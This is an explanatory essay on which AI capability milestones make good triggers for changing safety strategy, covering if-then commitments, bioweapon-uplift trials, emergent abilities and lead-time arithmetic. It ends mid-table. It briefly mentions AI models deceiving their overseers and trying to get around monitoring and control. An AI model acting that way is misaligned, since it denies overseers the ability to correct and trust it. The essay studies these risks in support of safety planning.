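# What makes an AI capability milestone a good trigger for changing AI safety strategy

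## What would it mean to change AI safety strategy at a milestone?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. Much of this work is technical. Alignment researchers look for ways to train models to do what people want. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing and why from its internal computations. AI control researchers design monitoring and restrictions meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them. The rest is mostly governance, which includes drafting laws and standards, negotiating between countries, and staffing the public bodies that test models. Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* instead groups the work by function: making new levels of capability safe, tracking how risky a given development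 is, and holding development back when safety requires it.

The systems that worry people most come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Outsiders follow their progress partly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Many newer benchmarks test AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code, rather than answering one question.

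People working on AI safety disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, and the right strategy depends on the answer. One way to plan despite this disagreement is to decide in advance which observation would change the strategy. A milestone is a specified level of AI capability, or an effect of it, that people can observe. It becomes a trigger once someone has decided that they will change what they do when AI reaches it.

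### Why timing matters

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which MacAskill and Taylor present as a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, and capabilities then climb fast. Most governments have barely adopted AI, and there is no binding international agreement. The AI safety community has plenty of money but not enough time to spend most of it well. By 2035, institutions have had a decade of practice with AI, and the leader may be Chinese. By 2045, the United States and China are about level, and capabilities probably climb more slowly after automation.

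Work that takes years to mature is more useful if the critical period starts later. Outreach to high-school students, or support for a state-level candidate who may later rise to national office, does little if that period starts in 2027. A detailed plan for cutting risk with existing techniques is most useful in that case. Strategy also depends on how fast capabilities improve once AI does the research. If they improve slowly, governments see problems before they need the solutions and can use AI labor to find them. If they improve quickly, anything that is going to help has to be ready beforehand.

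MacAskill and Taylor also quantify the choice, measuring the value of work against an AI takeover as the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one. They estimate that such a future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if automation arrives in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because an early transition carries a greater risk of concentrating power in a few hands. So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should favor the 2027 case only if they could cut it there by about 1.5 points or more, leaving aside which date is likelier. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this. Funders probably couldn't, since new projects need time before they can absorb large sums. The same news may therefore give a researcher more reason to switch than it gives a foundation.

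### What people have changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a fairly clear example. Its Safeguarded AI program builds mathematical tools for checking that systems behave safely, and it had earmarked £18 million for a competition to fund teams that would train specialized AI to use those tools. In November 2025 the program's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why he had cancelled the competition. He now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the skills anyway. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. ARIA moved the money into the tools themselves.

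Dalrymple describes no threshold set in advance, so this was a strategy change without a trigger. Applications were about to close when he told colleagues he would probably fund none of them, and the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. With a numerical threshold agreed a year earlier, they might have had that conversation before the applicants did their work.

Other research groups have changed strategy for more mixed reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that bear more directly on safety. One reason was that more capable models had made it possible to study new questions experimentally. But the team was also disappointed by how little the ambitious work, including its own, had achieved, and it is hard to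 tell which reason would have been enough on its own.

People disagree about whether a group should drop long-term theory at all when dates move closer. Vladimir Nesov, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), argues that even research with no hope of practical use for decades keeps its value, because AI systems could finish it. A half-developed theory gives people a direction to set for those systems, and without one they must rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. One commenter replied that every hour spent on deep theory is an hour taken from work on existing systems, and guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. Another noted that AI agents will only pursue an agenda if whoever directs them respects it. These replies weaken Nesov's point, but it still gives theorists a reason to leave their work in a state that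 someone else can pick up, which is itself a change of priorities.

Funders can spend sooner. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic grantmaker, committed $168 million to its AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The head of that work cites shortened timelines, based on progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the models. That is a general impression drawn from several signals rather than a single milestone. The grantmaker also expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be large enough to use their money, which would be a reason to expand now even if timelines had not shortened.

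For a campaigner, changing strategy means switching from asking for information to asking for limits. Anthropic's lobbying shows this pattern, though as a developer it is an interested party. The company had backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws were insufficient, citing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his call for "more serious and binding regulation." By September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had gone further. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for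 much longer.

Governments can build evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, equipment and access they need to test models themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials determined that its capabilities were similar to those that led to the Anthropic restrictions. Officials can make that comparison only if somebody has tested both models competently. A government cannot recruit testers within the week it needs them, so it has to decide to build this capacity well before models reach the capabilities it will need to test.

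### If we observe X, we do Y

The simplest way to write down such a decision is as a conditional: if we observe capability X, we do Y. This form comes from AI developers, the first of which published policies of this kind in late 2023. These policies, now called safety frameworks, link levels of capability to safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, described it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment as "if-then commitments," a term he credits to an earlier paper. A level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

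In his worked example, a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer then commits to deploying the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and to storing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even keep the model until it can.

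Testers can't run the real experiment, so they use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to carry out harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help. More often they give the model questions much easier than the real task, reasoning that a model that fails them is nowhere near the tripwire. Because these easier tests can rule out the danger but can't confirm it, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer and acting when a model seems close to the tripwire.

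This kind of commitment appeals because people can agree on it even if they disagree about dates. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect real safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing. Karnofsky acknowledges that voluntary promises will not, in the long run, stop companies from racing for large profits. He also says a developer might include an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to overtake it.

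### A demand with the condition left open

Employees of the developers addressed that problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of July 28. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and Pachocki, and Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories state that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

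The letter asks for the ability to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this explains much of the letter's support, since people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. OpenAI's endorsement refers to "some point in the future" when AI development may be accelerating so much that the world needs to pace it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, signed while saying he did not know whether or when that would be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as likely to be fatal, called the wording soft and objected that security measures and oversight would do little against machines that improve themselves.

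The letter supplies the "then" of Karnofsky's if-then form but barely specifies the "if". It is about automated AI research, but its signatories didn't commit to a degree of automation, or a rate of acceleration, at which the brake should go on. The letter probably had to be this vague to get a thousand signatures. As a result, signatories who agree completely with the letter could still disagree completely about when to apply the brake.

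### The developer's question and the outsider's

A milestone can be enough for a developer with a safety framework to decide which safeguards a particular model must have, yet be nearly useless to an outside researcher, foundation or ministry deciding what to work on now.

When a company's testers find that a model has reached the weapons tripwire, the company knows what to do. It can act on the finding even if it comes late, because it can withhold the model until the safeguards are ready. A researcher whose project needs four years has no such control over anyone's models. A finding about weapons advice is also little help in estimating how much time remains to solve other problems, such as models that deceive their overseers.

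ARIA's change of course shows the reverse. Four or five frontier models in a row had beaten expectations. That trend was enough for ARIA to redirect £18 million, but it would not help a security team decide how to protect any one of those models.

The consequences of a mistake also differ between organizations. A developer that acts on a false alarm has spent money on security it did not need yet, while a theory group that disbands in response to one may never get its people back. Developers can also test a model before outsiders see it. Outsiders often have to rely on the company's account, as they did when Anthropic declared in 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

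### Should plans depend on such measurements at all?

Some people who think about AI governance doubt that strategy should change at milestones. They argue that institutions respond slowly, so the best plans may be those that work across many circumstances without close attention to any of them. A stronger version of the argument is that the only distinction that matters is whether AI arrives soon and fast or later and more slowly. On this view, the signs already favor AI arriving soon, and if governance can work at all, the same measures would work whatever the value of a particular metric.

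The reply is that planning for slower scenarios is still useful even if faster ones are more likely, and that measurements can be part of a policy as well as help in choosing one. For example, a safety standard can require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release. The American restrictions of 2026 support this, since officials held back a particular model because of what it could do. But they do not show that legislatures can keep up, and Amodei complained in June that legislation moves very slowly.

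The skeptics seem right that small updates shouldn't change strategy. MacAskill and Taylor give different advice for 2027 and 2035, but their advice doesn't depend on whether the date is 2027 or 2028, and they think many strategies are worth pursuing across a range of dates. A foundation that rewrote its plans after every benchmark result would get very little done. This is a reason to have few triggers and to tie each one to a large change of plan. Slowness is a reason to pick an earlier milestone. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law gets no help from a signal that comes six months before the danger, but it could use one that comes three years before, if such a signal exists.

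## What makes a milestone usable as a trigger?

Most milestones that an outsider might use as an early signal would make bad triggers. Two published lists go furthest in explaining why. *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), an essay by the software engineer snewman, is about telling real progress in AI from noise. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a follow-up to his primer on if-then commitments, is about which capabilities should oblige a developer to act. Neither was written for people deciding what to work on, and neither list requires that the person who has to act be able to see the milestone. Adding that requirement and combining the lists gives six properties.

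### Six properties

A trigger must come early enough to leave time for the response, and how much warning a milestone gives depends on how fast AI is improving. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that developers can forecast the computing power behind a model early in its development, so a trigger based on computing power can fire before the model exists. Human-level AI is a much worse choice because it would arrive after the things people should be paying attention to, according to *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

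A milestone is clear if people who disagree about AI in general would still agree on whether AI had reached it. For example, it would be hard to dispute the result of one of snewman's candidates, a robot that can enter a stranger's house and do the laundry with as much guidance as a house-sitter would get, then do the same in several other houses. But an early OpenAI threshold referred to a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a weapon, and two careful testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

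The laundry robot lacks a different property, a connection to the risk. Somebody must be able to explain how reaching the milestone makes a particular harm more likely. Few steps separate the ability to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon from the harm it could cause, but there is no obvious way for the ability to do laundry to lead to catastrophe.

People with a stake in the result shouldn't be able to fake, exaggerate or hide a milestone. A laboratory trial can be fairly hard to manipulate if the researchers register in advance what counts as success and the scorers don't know which participants had AI. A company's own declaration is less reliable, because the company may have reasons to hide a milestone as well as to exaggerate it. Under Anthropic's earlier safety framework, reaching a higher threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's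 RSP v3.0* explains that one argument for replacing that framework was that it gave the company an incentive not to declare thresholds reached.

Whoever has to act on a milestone must also be able to observe it. A foundation can track data center spending through published figures. But in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, snewman says the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research is probably the most important thing to know, and isn't sure that anyone outside the leading developers will be able to see it.

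Finally, reaching the milestone has to make something worth doing that wasn't worth doing before. One good candidate, which ARIA had not written down, was the point at which ordinary frontier models could do the work its cancelled competition was meant to fund. The "point of no return" that some forecasters discuss is a bad candidate. The Forum post defines it loosely as the day when people working on AI risk lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly, so there is little left for them to do when it comes.

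### Proxies, flukes and disappearing tickets

In the 2023 essay, snewman sets four criteria for a milestone. It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate, indicate real impact on the economy and society, measure the thing of interest directly rather than through an easier proxy, and have no degenerate solutions, which meet the wording but miss the point. The essay is partly a response to a familiar cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes it, and people decide, once they understand how the program works, that the test never required intelligence.

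Researchers wanted to know whether computers could reason, which is hard to measure, so they asked whether computers could play good chess. A mechanical search through possible moves, with some rules of thumb for rating positions, turned out to be enough to play well. Similarly, GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023 even though it lacked much of what a practicing lawyer needs, such as memory, reliable reasoning over a long problem, and the habit of sticking to known facts. According to snewman, it passed because it had memorized a vast library of training material.

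Chess and the bar exam are reasonable tests for people, since someone who passes the bar exam can usually do the other things it is meant to indicate. But an AI system may have an entirely different mix of abilities. A chess game is self-contained, and an exam booklet contains everything a candidate needs to know about the question, so both can be scored consistently. Those same limits allow solutions that don't carry over to messier work. The essay contrasts these tests with self-driving cars, a real-world task on which progress had kept falling short of expectations while progress on artificial tests kept exceeding them.

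Degenerate solutions can affect real-world milestones too. A simple program called Racter met the milestone "an AI publishes a book" in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of more or less surreal prose and verse. It probably found a publisher only because a computer had written it. Any milestone of the form "AI does X for the first time" is open to this kind of fluke. For mathematical and scientific discoveries, snewman suggests counting only results that would merit publication whoever produced them, excluding specialized systems such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, and waiting for several results in different fields.

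The essay's most instructive proposed milestone is the percentage of open tickets in open-source software projects that an AI can resolve by itself. Tickets are requests for fixes and improvements, which many projects list publicly. They range from correcting a typo to several years of expert work, and one popular project had 1,654 open at the time. The work is real, the scale is continuous, and a high score would require planning, memory and insight.

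The flaw snewman finds is that the score would stay near zero however far AI advanced, because people would use AI to resolve the tickets it could handle, leaving open the ones it couldn't. Freezing today's list doesn't work well either, because the project's maintainers couldn't be frozen along with it to judge the solutions, and the answers might leak into later models' training data. David Glazer, who commented on a draft, suggested counting the share of closed tickets that AI had resolved without help. That share would change as AI improved, but it would be noisy, would lag behind what AI can do, and couldn't be used to assess a particular new model.

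The essay calls such milestones "self-polluting," and freelance marketplaces and job displacement have the same problem. It concludes that only two proposals meet all four of its requirements, doing the laundry and acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. That seems generous to the Putnam, an exam much like the ones the essay warns about. Neither milestone would show a safety researcher what to do next. The requirements exclude false signs of progress well, but they don't address how much time is left or what the progress endangers.

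### Starting from the harm

Karnofsky works in the other direction, from a catastrophe back to the capability that would make it possible. When he was writing, three companies had published detailed frameworks with capability thresholds, and none had explained how it chose them. He offers five criteria for choosing a tripwire:

1. There is a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how a model with the capability, if widely deployed without special precautions, would add to the risks society already faces.
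2. Reducing the risk could be hard. If a quick, cheap fix exists, a developer should apply it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without waiting for a tripwire. Securing a model's weights against determined thieves takes long preparation, so it suits an advance commitment.
3. The potential damage is very large. He looks for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
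4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
5. The capability might emerge fairly soon. He therefore sticks mostly to things that some humans can already do, and to work that an AI could carry out as a remote employee would.

Karnofsky's damage criterion counts only the harm that would remain after people had adapted, so it can exclude capabilities that would do damage at first. If AI became very good at fraud, for example, banks would probably respond by spending more on detection, perhaps using the same AI. A pandemic would leave less time to adapt. Karnofsky admits that his damage estimates are rough and that judgment calls are unavoidable. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He later led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework.

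The demanding test in the fourth criterion is what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest evaluation of the capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapon tripwire, volunteers would complete the harmless laboratory exercise from start to finish, and the exercise would be as hard as producing the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a catastrophe, since real attackers face obstacles that volunteers don't, but testers would have no harder practical test to give it. Karnofsky concludes that they should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it, even if the safeguards are costly.

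Describing a limit eval also helps testers choose the easier tests that rule out danger, since each should be one that a model must pass before it can pass the limit eval.

A limit eval is much less useful to an outsider, who can't hold the model back. By the time a model passes the hardest available test, the capability may already exist, so the lead time could be close to zero. An outsider would do better to watch for models passing the cheaper tests and accept that some passes will be false alarms.

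### Compute, capability and risk

The same trade-off appears in the choice of what to measure. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is set on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. A capability threshold is set on what the trained model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

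Compute is the easiest of these to measure but the least directly tied to harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, notes that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute than once thought necessary, and that many large models have only benign abilities. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

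Risk is what people actually care about, and nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. The arithmetic in Anterola, Ball and colleagues' *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) helps explain why. For each way an attack might happen, they write:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The risk from AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. In a hypothetical example, ten attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, give 100 expected deaths a year. A model that doubled the chance of success would add 100 more. Testing a model can help estimate the chance of success, but it reveals almost nothing about how many people will try, which matters just as much. Anterola and colleagues could estimate these quantities for cyberattacks, using rough numbers that they label as illustrative.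 For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

AI lacks the long record of failures that aviation regulators work from, so Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise. A company should decide how much risk is acceptable, work out roughly which capabilities would exceed it, and then base most of its decisions on those capabilities. This takes harm into account without making every decision depend on an unreliable risk estimate. But capabilities are only a proxy for risk, and a capability threshold doesn't account for attackers becoming more numerous or society getting better at stopping them.

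### Helping a novice build a weapon

A milestone that does well on one property tends to do badly on another. Signs that appear years ahead, such as a run of models that beat expectations, fit many different futures. Designers of a precise test have to decide who takes it and what counts as passing, and the test doesn't measure whatever they leave out. A realistic test takes people, equipment and months of work. Attempts to measure whether AI helps a novice build a biological weapon have run into all of these difficulties.

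Google DeepMind's first framework described the capability as "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats." That phrase is closely connected to the risk, but nobody could test it as written because it doesn't specify who counts as a non-expert, what they are making, or how much help is significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms. The paper comes from Amazon, itself a developer, and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the biological part, a novice is someone who has completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but has no degree in the field. The attack must aim at 100 or more casualties. Help means a statistically significant improvement over what similar people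 manage with an ordinary search engine.

Gupta and colleagues then divided participants into three groups. One wrote attack plans with a search engine, another wrote them with the model, and the third wrote them with a search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Comparing the groups shows whether the model helps someone start from nothing, and the revisions show whether it improves an existing plan. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

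Even this careful version gave different results depending on the standard used. Plans written with the model sometimes matched the standard of expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. So a trigger worded as "gives expert-level instructions" might have fired in cases where one worded as "makes novices' plans materially better" would not have. A vaguer threshold would have hidden the choice between these standards, and testers could have made it after seeing the results.

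The study covers only part of the threat. A hundred casualties is far below the catastrophes Karnofsky has in mind. The study also leaves out skilled attackers, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, observes that organized groups can pool skills and equipment, and that even a modest boost to a state program could matter more in absolute terms than a large boost to a lone amateur. Finally, the participants only wrote plans and did not have to make anything work.

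That last omission may be the most serious. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with novices in a real laboratory, which comes much closer to a limit eval. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, and gave them safe tasks modeled on the steps of building a virus. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI had finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

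This result does not show that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI improved performance by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for those models and those users. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even this trial was not fully realistic.

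Making the trial realistic also made it slower. It ran from June to August 2025, two new models came out before it finished, and the results appeared in February 2026. When Anthropic (2026) announced its revised framework that month, it said that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

Developers can run faster tests. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection had novices write plans for reconstructing a virus and checked them for 14 elements that a workable protocol would need. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the study was small, lacked statistical significance and didn't measure laboratory skill. The study compared Beam with Kimi K3, another company's model, rather than with a search engine. That is a sensible way to measure what releasing Beam would add, but it is flawed as a trigger, because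 a series of developers could each show that their model added very little to the last one while the total help available to a novice kept growing.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those passes didn't show that the risk was high, and the evidence from slower laboratory tests was ambiguous. As a precaution, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025. In effect, its trigger was being unable to show that the risk was low, which comes earlier than proof of danger and produces more false alarms. A company can accept those false alarms if it can add filters to its own product at reasonable cost. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and it found that its case to them was weak because it was still uncertain about the risk.

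## How early must a milestone come when progress is smooth?

Anyone who needs time to respond has to choose a point to act before the danger is proven. If capability rises steadily, nothing in the trend favors one point over another. An AI agent that can finish ten-hour tasks isn't different in kind from one that can finish nine-hour tasks. Whoever picks ten hours will have to defend that choice against people who prefer eight or twenty, and none of them can show that the others are wrong.

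Many people have hoped that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, would provide a natural dividing line. Toner (2026) thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022. ChatGPT, released that November, was below human level in most ways but was clearly general in a way that earlier AI had not been.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) suggests a scale instead. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI can recognize objects in pictures and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI can do problem sets, diagnose patients and handle most tasks in white-collar jobs, while a 1-month AGI can found a startup or make new scientific discoveries. A 1-year AGI can do nearly everything, because people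 can usually split longer projects into parts. Ngo uses time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is hard for both people and AI, and because long tasks are slow and expensive to train on. He judged that the systems existing at the time were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

One commenter objected that tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, and AI could soon do it. The commenter had also spent a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a laser-based sensor, and developing concepts that existed nowhere on the internet. He doubted that language models would ever do that without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think.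 Ngo's scale makes partial progress easier to discuss, but people still have to decide which value of t should change their plans.

### Do dangerous abilities arrive suddenly?

If dangerous abilities appeared abruptly once models reached a certain size, there would be a natural line after all, though models would cross it without warning. For a few years many researchers thought AI worked this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above chance. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM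 later beat chance without a major design change, using about five times as much compute as the largest models that had failed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time will answer about one question in a thousand correctly. At 90 percent accuracy per digit it will get 35 percent of the questions right, and at 99 percent it will get 90 percent right. The score can therefore shoot up from almost nothing while the skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and his coauthors switched to measures that give credit for getting closer, most of the curves became smooth.

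Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six of their tasks, small models assigned more and more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks.

Later work supports a mixed answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that jumps remain in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks even with a different measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. They found that some abilities appear only when prediction error falls below a certain point, and that the jump remains under smoother scoring.

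Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed at each size. The seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, some models learned to add numbers longer than any in training and the rest didn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained a single model at each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained under a continuous measure. A similar experiment, which retrained 80 partly randomized copies of a small language model, also produced two groups on multiple-choice questions, while a model three times larger learned the multiple-choice format every time.

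Nobody can repeat this at the frontier, where developers train each model once. If the pattern holds there, a developer whose new model lacks a dangerous ability can't tell whether models of that size are incapable of it or this one just happened not to learn it. The next model might have the ability without being much larger.

Forecasting might help in principle. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when small models would acquire certain abilities by watching for a known precursor. But the paper notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance from scale as a challenge. So testers should give partial credit wherever they can, since an all-or-nothing test can hide years of steady improvement. They should also expect an occasional jump that no scoring method would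 have revealed beforehand.

### The fire alarm argument

Even a good measurement may not get people to act together. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument for this. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three didn't react or report it, even when they started coughing. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

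He then argues against waiting for a similar signal before working on AGI safety:

1. If aliens were due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. Anyone with a real reason to wait would have a schedule of what to do and when.
2. Big developments often look decades away until just before they happen. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.
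3. The timing depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else knows less than they do.
4. Researchers always work on problems that are hard with current tools, so their work will feel hard right up to the end.
5. Most confident forecasts aren't based on any model of progress. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

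Yudkowsky concludes that any sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute. Skill at chess had already proved a poor sign of general ability. He thought a computer's 2016 victory at Go showed more general progress, but he admitted that others could reasonably argue it didn't. He also doubts that a clearer sign would help much, because institutions that ignore the evidence they already have are unlikely to become competent when they get more.

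Yudkowsky's prediction of continued disagreement has held up fairly well. The employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 agreed that automated AI research could be close, but they did not agree on when to slow down. Yudkowsky also expected prominent lab leaders to dismiss catastrophic risk until the very end. That looks wrong so far, since Amodei and Pachocki both signed.

Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasting at the research group AI Impacts, doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed seated while a real alarm rang. She argues that concern about a danger usually builds gradually, as a few people risk embarrassment and make it easier for others to join them. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition from their colleagues, until they held a conference on it at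 Asilomar. People were investigating damage to the ozone layer before an official American report endorsed the hypothesis in 1976. Neither case needed a single unmistakable event. Grace doesn't claim that this gradual process is good enough, and the uneven response to COVID-19 suggests that it often isn't.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a different point using a 20-sided die. If you roll it until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls, and you should still expect that just before the 1 comes up. This forecast is rational, but it gives no warning. If AGI depends on unpredictable breakthroughs, AI forecasts may give no warning either. A steady trend is more useful because people can count backward from a point on it.

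Yudkowsky also complained that nobody had described an alarm, argued convincingly for how much time it would leave, and named the projects that should start only after it goes off. Anyone proposing a trigger ought to be able to do all three.

### Counting back from the danger

Suppose that danger begins at capability level D, and that capability doubles every d months. It takes m months to detect that AI has reached a given level, and the response takes another R months. The response has to be finished when AI reaches D, so AI must reach the trigger R + m months earlier. Capability doubles (R + m)/d times in that period, which gives:

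trigger level = D × 2<sup>−(R + m)/d</sup>

With a twelve-month response and three months for detection, the trigger belongs at about 1/4.4 of D if capability doubles every 7 months, and at about 1/18 of D if it doubles every 3.6 months. Measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish have given doubling times in roughly this range. The trigger falls very quickly as the response gets longer, as this table shows for three months of detection:

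| Time needed to respond | Trigger if capability doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
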